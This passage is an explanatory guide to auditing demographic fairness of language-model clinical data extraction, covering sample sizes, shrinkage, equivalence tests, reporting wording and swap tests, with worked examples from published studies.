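*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) contains 400 questions about the records of 43 Boston hospital patients, such as whether a condition was current, past or a relative's. Stinard's system looks up relevant facts before a language model answers. Its best version correctly answered 71.7% of questions about White patients and 61.8% of those about non-White patients. Without the lookup, the figures were 22.4% and 20.0%, so the lookup improved accuracy more for White patients.

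If all 400 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the gap of 10 points would run from about −1 to 20. But the 110 questions about non-White patients concern only ten people, and an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to about −5 to 25 points. Stinard labels the table underpowered, publishes it "for transparency" and warns that the analysis cannot rule out meaningful differences. That is a fair reading, and readers can check it because the table gives the number of patients and questions in each group. A larger sample would not have fixed the reference answers, though. Stinard checked those for 120 of the questions and found that 56% were defective.

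Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, are less cautious. They had 11 models rate symptoms from transcripts of research interviews with 373 people, which are not clinical notes but pose a similar task. They report that disparities were minimal across most demographic groups. These are the differences in true positive rate, or recall, for one of their best models:

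| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native and White | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.25 |
| Female and male | 0.02 | −0.06 to 0.10 |
| Non-binary and male | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.21 |

The estimates for Asian and female participants are small, but the interval for American Indian and Alaska Native participants includes a difference of 25 points. Only 4.4% of the sample, or about 16 people, were non-binary. The word "minimal" fits some of the estimates but none of the upper limits. Showing that a gap is small requires an equivalence test, which the next section explains. The intervals may also be too narrow if the bootstrap did not keep each participant's transcript sections together, since there were nearly 13 per participant. Zhu and colleagues list subgroup size among their limitations.

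Shah, Abel and colleagues (2026) decided how to handle small subgroups before collecting any data. Their protocol, *Large Language Models for Clinical Data Extraction in Workplace Injury Rehabilitation*, describes a pilot study of 50 charts from a Canadian program for injured workers. They will use 10 charts to write prompts, 25 to fine-tune two of the models and only 15 for the final test. They plan to compare groups by sex, age, language, occupation and industry, but not by race.

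Shah and colleagues will give exact intervals for each group and treat the results as preliminary signals, not as evidence for or against bias. They set no threshold for an acceptable disparity because 15 charts could not support one. They expect the pilot to detect gross disparities, but a disparity would have to be very large to reach significance. Suppose the test set has eight men and seven women, all with a particular injury documented in their charts. If the model finds the injury in all eight men, it would have to miss it in at least four of the seven women for Fisher's test to be significant. Shah and colleagues could detect smaller disparities without annotating more charts by also using the 25 training charts to test the models they do not fine-tune, which would give those models 40 test charts.

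The pilot is small because three people have to read every chart. Its grant of 10,000 Canadian dollars paid for planning and has ended. Shah and colleagues write that adding a second rehabilitation program would either halve the sample from each program or exhaust their annotators. They intend to use the fairness results to guide a later phase with about 1,738 records.

### Annotating more patients from small groups

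The most direct remedy is to decide how many patients each group needs before annotation starts. Auditors can choose a number that gives the desired power, as in the calculation that gave 168 Asian patients, or the desired interval width. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses interval width and notes that researchers can apply this approach within minority subgroups. At a recall of 0.90, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 138 patients with the condition (1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10/0.05²), and a margin of 10 points requires about 35.

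These calculations require a guess about recall before the audit has measured it. With the Bayesian method, researchers can enter a range of plausible values instead of one, then choose a sample large enough to have, say, a 90% chance of reaching the intended interval width.

Random sampling requires reading many charts to find enough patients from a small group. In the example, 5% of patients with the condition are Asian and one chart in five documents the condition. An audit that kept this mix would reach 80% power with about 131 Asian patients with the condition, fewer than 168 because the White sample would grow too, but it would have to read about 13,100 charts to find them. If the auditors instead keep their original 2,000 charts and then read only Asian patients' charts, they need 148 more patients with the condition, or about 740 more charts. At 15 minutes a chart for each of two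 annotators, the additional reading would take 370 hours, compared with about 5,550 if they continued sampling at random.

Oversampling, which means deliberately including extra patients from a group, distorts the overall score but not recall within the group. If recall is 0.80 for the 168 Asian patients and 0.90 for the other 380, recall averaged over all 548 patients is 0.87. In the hospital's real mix of 20 Asian patients to every 380 others, it is 0.895. Auditors correct this by reweighting, which here means counting each Asian patient as 20/168, or about 0.12, of a patient when they calculate the overall score.

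The auditors should choose the extra charts at random within the group. If they instead searched for patients who already have a diagnosis code for the condition, nearly every chart would be usable, but those charts may state the diagnosis more clearly than others, which would overstate the model's performance for the oversampled group.

Some developers have enough patients in a subgroup to test on but do not annotate their notes. The cohort in *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* included 67 Black patients, but probably only about four were in the test set. Testing on 30 of the 67 would have required labeling about 26 more notes by hand and training the model on slightly fewer Black patients.

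### Pooling hospitals and merging groups

A hospital may not have 168 Asian patients with the condition. Ten hospitals with 20 each would have 200, but pooling their data can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist at any of the hospitals. Suppose a model's recall is 0.95 for everyone at one hospital, which has 90 White and 10 Asian patients, and 0.80 for everyone at another, which has 50 of each. Pooled recall is 0.90 for White patients and 0.83 for Asian patients, a gap of 7 points that comes entirely from differences between the hospitals. Auditors should compare groups within each hospital first and then average the gaps.

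Large differences between sites are realistic. In the psychosis study, 58% of the sites had a true positive rate that differed by more than 10 points from the rate at the largest site.

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sharing notes, but hospitals may be able to share results. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for organizations that use the same AI model and want to know how well it works for their own groups. The method requires only each group's average score and size, plus an estimate of how much individual scores vary. It starts from the other sites' results and adjusts them using the local data. In tests on speech recognition and tabular data, adding even one other site made the estimates more accurate. Nobody appears to have tried it on clinical extraction, where hospitals would first have to agree on race categories and on what counts as a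 correct answer.

Merging groups costs less but can hide a gap that affects only one of them. If the auditors in the example combine their Black, Latino and Asian patients, they have 120 patients to compare with the 280 White ones. Power to detect a 10-point gap rises to 69% if recall is 0.80 in all three groups. If recall is 0.80 only for Asian patients and 0.90 for everyone else, the merged group's recall is 0.88, and the test has about an 8% chance of finding a gap, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Merging therefore works when the groups share a problem, but the auditors do not know in advance whether they do.

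### Borrowing strength from other groups

Hierarchical models are a compromise between scoring each group alone and merging them all. They assume that recall varies between groups but is usually similar, so each group's data say something about the others. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In practice the model moves each group's score toward the average, and moves it furthest where there are fewest patients, which is known as shrinkage. A simple version is:

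adjusted recall = overall recall + w × (group recall − overall recall)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of patients in the group, σ² is the variance of a single patient's result (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09), and τ is the typical difference between a group's true recall and the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for estimating τ from the scores. For the example audit, the formula gives a τ of about 0.03. The weight for Asian patients is then 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.09/20), or 0.17.

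| Group | Patients | Measured recall | Weight (w) | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 280 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Black | 70 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Latino | 30 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Asian | 20 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

The gap between White and Asian patients falls from 12 points to about 3. That is a reasonable best guess if most gaps are small, but it depends heavily on τ, which can't be estimated well from only four groups. With a τ of 0.06, adjusted recall for Asian patients would be 0.86.

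Shrinkage can also hide a real problem. If true recall for Asian patients is 0.80, the adjusted figure will average 0.88 across repeated audits of 20 Asian patients each. Only a larger sample would bring that average closer to the true value. With 168 Asian patients, the weight would be 0.63 and the adjusted recall would average 0.84.

Herlihy and colleagues tested fuller versions of this idea on hospital records of patients with diabetes. They treated about 74,000 admissions as the truth and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from them. Dividing a sample by sex, age and race gave 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten members. Six of the 5,000 patients were Hispanic women over 80. The researchers' regression estimates a model's performance for these women partly from its performance for other women, Hispanic patients and people over 80. This method and two simpler kinds of shrinkage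 were all much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer.

Shrunken estimates are more accurate, but their uncertainty is harder to calculate. They are biased by design, so the usual intervals around them are too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues used a special bootstrap to get intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. They know of no standard way to calculate intervals for the two simpler methods. Another Bayesian method they tried had the narrowest intervals, but these contained the true value too rarely.

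Shrinkage is most useful when auditors want to identify the worst group. When there are many small groups, the one with the lowest score is often there by chance. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated drug trials in which the drug failed in one subgroup. Unadjusted estimates identified that subgroup as the worst in 51% of simulations, compared with 65% for one of the shrinkage methods. The unadjusted 95% intervals for whichever subgroup looked worst contained the true effect only 81% of the time.

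Auditors can therefore use adjusted scores to decide which group to investigate first, but should publish each group's raw counts and exact interval beside them. An adjusted recall of 0.88 for 20 Asian patients mostly reflects how the model performs for everyone else. Even with their more efficient method, Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in the rate of missed cases. They concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question, not that the rates were equal.

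## What a non-significant result shows and how to report it

Many researchers are less cautious than Herlihy and colleagues. When they test for a gap and get a p-value above 0.05, they report that the model is unbiased.

A p-value cannot show that the groups are equal, because its calculation assumes that they are. It can only provide evidence against that assumption. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a p-value above 0.05 formally implies only that the data would not be surprising if the null hypothesis were true. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) says the only safe kind of wording is that there was "no statistically significant difference" between the groups, and adds that around half of research papers wrongly report such results as showing no effect.

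### The same p-value from very different evidence

Suppose two audits compare recall between White and Black patients, and both have a p-value of about 0.50:

| | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 1 point | 1.5 points | −2 to 4 points |
| Second audit | 10 points | 15 points | −19 to 39 points |

The first audit rules out most worrying gaps, while the second rules out almost nothing. Yet both models would pass if a p-value above 0.05 counted as a pass. Under that rule, a developer could make a pass nearly certain by testing very few patients, and correcting for multiple tests would make passing even easier.

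The same mistake can affect a choice between models. Suppose one model has a gap of 8 points (p = 0.008) and another has a gap of 5 points (p = 0.10), each with a standard error of 3 points. If the auditors tested the models on separate patients, the difference between the two gaps is 3 points with a standard error of 4.2 (p = 0.48). The audits therefore provide very little evidence that the second model is fairer, even though only the first has a significant gap.

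### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test can show that a gap is probably too small to matter, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. Before they see the data, the auditors set an equivalence margin, the largest gap they judge too small to matter. In this test, the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin. The auditors need enough data to reject that hypothesis, so a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

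The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 5 percentage points, one test asks whether the data are inconsistent with recall being 5 points or more higher for White patients. The other does the same for recall being 5 points or more lower. The statistics are:

z₁ = (margin − gap)/standard error

z₂ = (margin + gap)/standard error

The groups count as equivalent only if both statistics are above 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. Auditors usually report the larger of the two p-values.

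A confidence interval gives the same answer as the two one-sided tests. The result shows equivalence if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the two methods as the same decision expressed in two ways, though the interval also shows which gaps remain plausible.

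Suppose a model finds the condition in 252 of 280 White patients and 18 of 20 Asian patients, so measured recall is 0.90 in both groups. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 × (1/280 + 1/20)) = 0.069

The 90% interval is 0 ± 1.645 × 0.069, or about −11 to 11 points. It extends well beyond the margin, and both one-sided tests have a p-value of 0.24. The audit is inconclusive, even though the measured gap is exactly zero and an ordinary test would give a p-value of 1. The simple formula is rough because there are only two misses among the Asian patients. Combining the two groups' Wilson intervals gives a range from −7 to 16 points, which extends further toward worse recall for Asian patients.

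Now suppose the model finds the condition in 900 of 1,000 White patients and 450 of 500 Black patients. Recall is again 0.90 in both groups, but the standard error is 0.016 and the 90% interval is about −3 to 3 points. Both one-sided tests have a p-value of 0.001, so recall is equivalent within 5 points.

An auditor can also compare how well two specific hypotheses explain the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If recall for White patients is known to be 0.90, finding 18 of 20 Asian patients is only 1.2 times as likely when their recall is also 0.90 as when it is 0.85. Finding 450 of 500 Black patients is about 230 times as likely at a recall of 0.90 as at 0.85. Halsey cites a proposal to treat a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong. However, the ratio compares only the two values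 the auditor has chosen, and the true recall could be neither.

Equivalence tests also work for other scores. For a mean F1 or a weighted kappa, auditors can use the patient-level bootstrap and take the middle 90% of the resampled gaps. The free calculator from Tomek and colleagues includes a rank-based test, whose margin is a range for the probability that a patient from one group outscores a patient from the other. Even with a seemingly strict range such as 0.45 to 0.55, this test, like other rank tests, could pass a model that fails badly for a few patients.

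A hospital that only wants to know whether the model is at least 5 points worse for Black patients can run one of the two tests, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test. Researchers who will use the extracted data to compare the groups need both tests, because unusually high recall in one group would also distort the comparison.

### Four possible results

Lakens points out that an ordinary test and an equivalence test together have four possible results. These invented audits all use a margin of 5 points:

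| Patients | Recall | 90% interval for the gap | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.90 and 0.90 | −3 to 3 points | No | Yes |
| 10,000 and 5,000 | 0.90 and 0.88 | 1 to 3 points | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 and 500 | 0.90 and 0.84 | 3 to 9 points | Yes | No |
| 280 and 20 | 0.90 and 0.90 | −11 to 11 points | No | No |

An ordinary significance test alone cannot distinguish the first audit from the last, even though one supports using the model and the other supports annotating more charts.

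The second audit has found a real gap that is too small to matter by the auditors' own standard. Such results are common in very large samples. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations* (2026), an audit of 25,380 dental X-ray assessments, provides an example from outside extraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly worse prognoses when the prompt described the patient as female. The shift was 0.014 points on a five-point scale, with a p-value below 0.001. These figures imply that the 90% interval ends at about 0.02 points, so the result would be equivalent under almost any sensible margin. The researchers had missed Gemini's sex effects when they used Mann-Whitney tests, which did not account for the same X-rays appearing repeatedly. A non-significant result can therefore come from an unsuitable test as well as from a small sample.

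In the third audit, the model does worse for the second group, but the data do not show whether the gap is larger than the 5-point margin. To show that it is larger, the whole interval would have to lie above 5 points.

### Choosing and defending a margin

Specifying the margin is the main difficulty in equivalence testing, according to *Replication of null results* (2024). Researchers must judge how large a gap is acceptable, because no statistical formula can determine it. Tomek and colleagues argue that this subjectivity is not a flaw, provided researchers state the margin prominently and justify it.

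The best justification is based on how the hospital will use the data. If a registry receives charts for 2,000 Black patients with a condition each year, a 5-point gap in recall means 100 more missed cases than if recall were equal. For a researcher, recall of 0.90 in one group and 0.85 in another makes an equally common condition look about 6% rarer in the second group. That may be acceptable in a study looking for a 30% difference, but not in one looking for a 5% difference.

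The margin should also depend on the model's accuracy, because the same drop in recall causes a larger relative increase in missed cases when recall is high. A drop from 0.90 to 0.85 raises the share of missed cases from 10% to 15%, while a drop from 0.98 to 0.93 more than triples it, from 2% to 7%.

Other justifications for a margin are weaker. Drug regulators compare how much of a generic medicine and of the original reaches the blood, and they accept the generic as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Applied to recall, that range would allow 0.90 in one group and 0.73 in another. Halsey's invented example about deer heart rates bases the margin on measurement error, and an auditor could use the typical disagreement between two human annotators in the same way. But random human errors largely cancel out over many patients, while a gap between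 groups does not.

Lakens suggests setting the margin at the smallest effect researchers have enough power to study when they have no better basis for choosing it. That may be reasonable for a psychologist testing a vague theory, but it is a poor rule for a safety check, because the smaller the audit, the larger the gap that would count as negligible. With 280 White and 20 Asian patients, for example, an equivalence test has 80% power only if the margin is at least about 20 percentage points.

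A developer has an interest in a wide margin, so clinicians and others who will use the data should help choose it before anyone scores the model. Otherwise the developer in the third audit, where the interval runs from 3 to 9 points, could choose a margin of 10 and declare the groups equivalent. Publishing the interval gives some protection, because readers can apply a stricter margin.

Narrow margins require many patients. If recall is 0.90 in both groups, an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points needs about 617 patients with the condition in each group for 80% power. With only 280 White patients, power could never exceed about 75%, however many Asian patients the auditors added. These figures assume no true gap, and power is lower if there is one, even one the auditors consider harmless. In the audit of 1,000 and 500 patients, power is about 84% with no gap and about 53% with a true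 gap of 2 points.

An auditor who wants to claim equivalence in all of ten fields can test each at the usual level, because the claim requires every test to pass. But if the tests are independent and each has 84% power, a model with no gaps will pass all ten only about 17% of the time. An auditor who reports whichever fields passed should correct for the number of tests, because a field whose true gap equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing.

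### The Pennsylvania seizure study

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania changed both their tests and their wording across publications of the same project. They had trained a language model to determine from a clinic note whether a patient had a seizure since the last visit or within the past year, whichever was shorter. They wanted to use its answers to compare seizure outcomes between groups of patients, so they first checked whether the model was biased.

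*Disparities in seizure outcomes revealed by large language models* (Xie, Ojemann and colleagues, preprint, September 2023) compared the model's performance by race, ethnicity, sex, income and insurance in notes that people had annotated. It reported "no differences" in accuracy or in positive and negative class balance, and concluded that there was "no evidence" of intrinsic bias. Class balance usually means that, among patients with the same true outcome, the model's average score is the same in each group.

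In a conference abstract presented in December 2023, Xie and colleagues reported no significant differences using Fisher's exact test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest distance between their cumulative curves. They called the accuracies and false negative rates "unbiased" and said this indicated that "our findings were not confounded by algorithmic failures".

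The tests are too weak to support that last step. The main analysis in the abstract used 79,926 visits, but the researchers could check the model only on annotated notes. Suppose recall for recent seizures were 0.90 in one group and 0.85 in another. A few hundred notes would usually be too few to detect this gap. But if half the visits in each group followed a seizure, the model would detect seizures at 45% of visits in one group and 42.5% in the other. With about 40,000 independent visits per group, that false difference would be seven times its standard error. A bias too small to detect in the annotated notes could therefore easily produce a significant result in the main analysis.

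Xie, Ojemann and colleagues (2024) published the journal version in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* under the same title as the preprint. It adds equivalence tests to the tests for differences and reports "little evidence" of intrinsic bias, where the preprint reported "no evidence". The new wording is better because it describes the strength of the evidence and leaves room for some doubtful comparisons. The equivalence tests are the bigger improvement because they can provide positive evidence that performance is similar.

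How strongly a non-significant result supports equal accuracy depends on the equivalence margin and the number of notes. *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers* (Ojemann, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the research group's dataset of 1,000 notes by epilepsy specialists, each annotated by three people. The researchers trained a model on 700 notes and tested it on the other 300, and it was right about 84% of the time. If the 300 notes came equally from women and men, the 90% interval for a gap in accuracy would extend about 7 points in each direction. If only 30 came from one racial group, it would extend about 12 points. A test set of this size could not establish equivalence within 5 points in either case.

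### A claim of equity from 200 X-rays

The seizure researchers added the tests they needed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, relied on non-significance alone. Their model, UniRG-CXR, writes reports from chest X-rays, which is a different task from extraction, but the reasoning about groups is the same. They scored each report by its similarity to a radiologist's report, using a combined measure on which higher is better, and made 12 comparisons by sex, age and race. These are four of them:

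| Comparison | Mean scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.01 and 1.02 | −0.01 |
| White and non-White patients | 1.06 and 0.96 | 0.10 |
| White and non-White women | 1.13 and 0.92 | 0.22 |
| White and non-White men | 1.03 and 1.04 | −0.01 |

Liu and colleagues give every p-value only as "p ≥ 0.05" and publish no intervals for these differences. They conclude that the model has "equitable performance across demographics".

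The test set contained 200 X-ray studies, and the comparison between White and non-White women used only the studies from women. No interval is given, but a p-value of at least 0.05 means that the 95% interval includes zero. The significance test assumes that the interval is symmetric around the observed difference of 0.22, so the interval must also reach at least 0.44. The comparison therefore shows little, because the data are compatible with both no gap and a gap twice as large as the one observed.

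Elsewhere in the article, Liu and colleagues describe their model's lead on data from outside its training set as substantial. On 11,815 outside X-ray studies, it scored 1.11 and a competitor, MedGemma, scored 0.92, a difference of 0.19. By that standard, a possible gap of 0.22 between White and non-White women is also substantial, and the right response is to test more women.

They also point out that their model scored higher in every group than the second-best model. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it could still work less well for some patients than for others.

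### What a passed equivalence test leaves open

A passing result applies only to the score, field and patients the auditors tested. Equivalent recall for diabetes is not evidence of equivalent recall for the date of a stroke, or of equivalent precision for diabetes. It is also an average over each group. In the X-ray study, women and men scored almost equally overall, but White women scored 0.11 higher than White men and non-White women scored 0.12 lower than non-White men.

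An audit's result also depends on who wrote the notes. The Pennsylvania model's accuracy was 84% on notes by epilepsy specialists, 67% on notes by other neurologists and 52% on notes by clinicians outside neurology. Suppose the model is equally accurate for two groups on each kind of note, but clinicians outside neurology write 10% of one group's notes and 40% of the other's, and epilepsy specialists write the rest. Overall accuracy would then be 81% for the first group and 71% for the second. An audit that used only epilepsy specialists' notes would have found the groups equivalent.

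Each new version of a model needs its own test. Ojemann and colleagues repeated their analysis of seizure outcomes with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, in place of the one they had trained. Ten of the 11 significant findings remained, but the effect of female sex was significant with only one of the two models. A conclusion about patients can therefore depend on which model was used to extract data from their notes, even when most of the results agree, though this difference does not show that either model was biased by sex.

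The test also depends on the reference standard being correct. If annotators make the same mistakes as the model, the performance figures for both groups can be wrong, and a large audit can still show convincingly that they are equivalent. Including more patients narrows the confidence interval but does not remove this error.

### What guidelines ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) sets minimum reporting standards for studies of clinical prediction models. Under these standards, researchers should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and describe anything they did to address fairness. If people judge the outcome subjectively, researchers should also report those people's qualifications and demographic characteristics, which in an extraction audit would mean those of the annotators. Its developers aimed the statement mainly at non-generative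 models.

TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts the guideline to large language models, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, some of which apply only to certain tasks. It covers the data, the model and its prompts, code sharing, fairness and the setting where people will use the model. Neither guideline requires an equivalence margin, so a researcher can follow both, report an interval from −11 to 11 points and still call the model fair.

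Many studies do not address fairness. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* (2026) reviewed nine studies of extraction from breast cancer pathology reports. Only one fully reported how it addressed fairness, and six did not mention fairness. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies and found that few addressed fairness or bias.

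### Wording for a results paragraph

A results paragraph should give the counts in each group, the gap, its interval, the margin and when the auditors chose it. For the audit of 280 White and 20 Asian patients, it could read:

> The model found the condition in 252 of 280 White patients (90%) and 18 of 20 Asian patients (90%), a gap of 0 percentage points (90% CI −7 to 16; positive values mean lower recall for Asian patients). Before scoring the model, we chose an equivalence margin of 5 points. The interval extends beyond this margin, so our results are inconclusive, and recall could be up to 16 points lower for Asian patients.

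For the audit of 1,000 White and 500 Black patients, the auditors can claim more:

> The model found the condition in 900 of 1,000 White patients (90%) and 450 of 500 Black patients (90%), a gap of 0 percentage points (90% CI −3 to 3). The interval lies within the 5-point margin we chose before scoring the model, so recall for this condition was equivalent within that margin in this sample. We tested one version of the model on notes from one hospital and did not compare precision.

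If the ordinary test is significant but the equivalence test is not, as in the audit with recalls of 0.90 and 0.84, the paragraph should state the gap first:

> Recall was 6 percentage points lower in the second group (90% CI 3 to 9; p < 0.001 for a difference). The interval extends beyond our 5-point margin, so we cannot rule out a gap large enough to matter.

Auditors should also report the number of comparisons they made and exact p-values, both raw and adjusted. When groups are too small for a useful equivalence test, they can follow *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, which states that its small subgroups rule out strong conclusions about fairness and gives the number of patients and notes in each. The abstract needs the same care as the results section, because shortening the findings can easily turn "no evidence of a gap" into "no gap".

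## Tests that change only the patient's stated sex or race

Even an audit of thousands of patients compares different people with different notes. If recall is lower for women, the model may be reacting to the word "woman", or women's notes may be harder to extract from. A demographic swap test isolates the first possibility: auditors change only the stated sex or race in a text and check whether the extraction changes.

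### Making the two versions

The test has five steps:

1. Choose texts like those the model will read in practice.
2. Write a version of each text for every group.
3. Check that nothing else has changed.
4. Run the model on every version with the same prompt and settings.
5. Count the pairs with different answers, and note the direction of each change.

Changing a patient's stated sex usually means changing several words in the note. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage advice, swaps pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male" and nouns such as "wife" and "husband". Rules like these can accidentally change the medical facts. Suppose a note about a woman says that her father had a heart attack at 58. Doctors usually count a heart attack in a close relative as early if it happens before 55 in a man or 65 in a woman, so changing "father" to "mother" would give the patient a family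 history of early heart disease. Auditors should change only the words that describe the patient.

Some texts don't make sense when the patient's sex is changed. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, left out pregnancy and complaints involving the testicles, ovaries, prostate or cervix. Rickman left out care records that mentioned domestic violence. He had Llama 3 write the swapped versions, then kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, not counting gendered words.

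Many notes never state the patient's race, so auditors have to insert it. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tried both an explicit label ("a 38-year-old Black woman") and a name, such as Lakisha Washington. A name may read more naturally, but it can itself affect the model's answer. Google's Gemma 3 rated a White man's pain 0.13 points out of 10 lower than other patients' when he was called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points lower when he was called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only name used for White men, the difference could have looked like an effect of race.

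### McNemar's test

Suppose auditors take 200 notes that document a condition and write each one as if about a man and as if about a woman. The model's answers are:

| | Found in woman's version | Missed in woman's version |
|---|---|---|
| Found in man's version | 168 | 12 |
| Missed in man's version | 2 | 18 |

Recall is 180/200, or 0.90, for the men's versions and 170/200, or 0.85, for the women's. McNemar's test uses only the 14 pairs in which the model was right once and wrong once. If the stated sex made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is:

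p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91)/2¹⁴ = 0.013

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 14 tosses. The 2 in front doubles the total to include the ways to get zero, one or two tails.

If the same recalls had come from 200 men and 200 different women, Pearson's chi-square test would give a p-value of 0.13. A p-value of 0.013 would require about 540 patients in each group. The paired test has more power because both versions of a note describe the same illness in the same style, so differences in difficulty between notes don't obscure the gap.

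Auditors who only want to know whether answers change don't need a reference standard. They can apply McNemar's test to the model's yes-or-no answers instead of to whether each answer was right. This saves the cost of annotation but doesn't show which answer is correct.

### The 2024 study of social determinants

*Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early swap test on a clinical extraction task. The models labeled sentences that mentioned employment, housing, transportation, parenthood, relationships or social support. One task covered any such mention, and the other covered only adverse ones, such as unemployment. The researchers fine-tuned two of Google's open Flan-T5 models on notes about cancer patients in Boston and compared them with ChatGPT, which they did not fine-tune.

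Privacy rules kept real notes out of ChatGPT, so the test used sentences that GPT-3.5 had invented. GPT-4 then inserted a race or ethnicity and a gender. A sentence beginning "Widower admits fears", for example, might become "Hispanic widower admits fears". After people had checked the results, 419 sentences remained for the first task and 253 for the second. The researchers counted how often a model labeled the two versions differently:

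| Task | Fine-tuned models | ChatGPT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 14.3% | 21.5% | 0.007 |
| Adverse mention | 9.9% | 18.2% | 0.005 |

Guevara and colleagues used chi-square tests to compare several groups and two-proportion z-tests to compare two. In the first task, ChatGPT changed its answer significantly more often after a female descriptor was inserted than after a male one (p = 0.01). No other difference between groups was significant within either model. Hispanic descriptors changed the most answers in the first task, and Black descriptors changed the most in the second. They write that the lack of significance "may be due to the small numbers".

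Only 84 of the 419 sentences had a Black descriptor, and 113 had a White one. At the overall rates of change, a comparison of these two groups would have 80% power only to detect a difference of roughly 14 to 17 percentage points or more.

Another weakness is that the study apparently gave each sentence only one descriptor. It compared each sentence with its own unlabeled version, but compared female and male descriptors across different sentences. If GPT-4 happened to put more female descriptors into ambiguous sentences, ChatGPT would change more of those answers even if sex had no effect. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, a study of police reports, has a better design. It rewrote each of 100 reports in 15 versions, one for every combination of five race descriptions and three sex descriptions, so researchers can compare any two groups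 on the same reports.

The z-tests assumed that the fine-tuned models and ChatGPT were given different sentences, when they were given the same ones. McNemar's test would have suited that comparison better and might well have given even smaller p-values, so the evidence that ChatGPT was more sensitive to the insertions is fairly strong. The evidence of bias is weaker, because the researchers counted changes rather than errors, and any rewording might have changed some answers.

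### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on clinical extraction with models from 2025 or 2026. Rickman's study of real care records comes closest, but it tested summaries rather than extraction.

The 2023 study *In the Name of Fairness* tested tools that find and remove people's names, a narrower kind of extraction. The researchers inserted names typical of different groups into the same 100 discharge-note templates to make 16,000 notes. Eight of the nine tools had a significant gap by race. The services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google all found White and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. But swapping the names changed the words the tools had to find, so these gaps are weak evidence about whether a patient's race affects the extraction of a diagnosis.

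Young and Matthews's pain study is much larger, with 58,080 responses from 17 models, including recent ones, some tested with several settings. None of its 1,386 comparisons between White men and another group remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of the 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The results for opioids were less precise. The pain ratings are good evidence against a large effect of stated race or sex, but they test the models' judgment rather than their ability to find a fact in a note.

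### Separating the label from chance

A language model can give different answers to the same text. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* attributes any difference in diagnosis between the two members of a matched pair to the demographic change. This is correct only if the model would have given the same answer again to an unchanged text.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models give different answers to the same case. They ran the same 16 invented cases through their main model ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time, and this rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The main model's runs disagreed most often, 17.9% of the time, on whether to be cautious about controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Extraction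 fields with vague definitions may be similarly unstable.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. A model they used through an online service still gave different answers 2.3% of the time. Auditors should therefore measure this rate, which Bellibatlu and colleagues call the instability floor, on the exact model and settings they will use.

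They also show why comparing the two rates is not enough. Suppose a note is vague, and the model extracts a condition in 30% of runs when the patient is a man and 40% when she is a woman. The chances of disagreement are:

- two runs of the man's version: 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42%
- two runs of the woman's version: 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 48%
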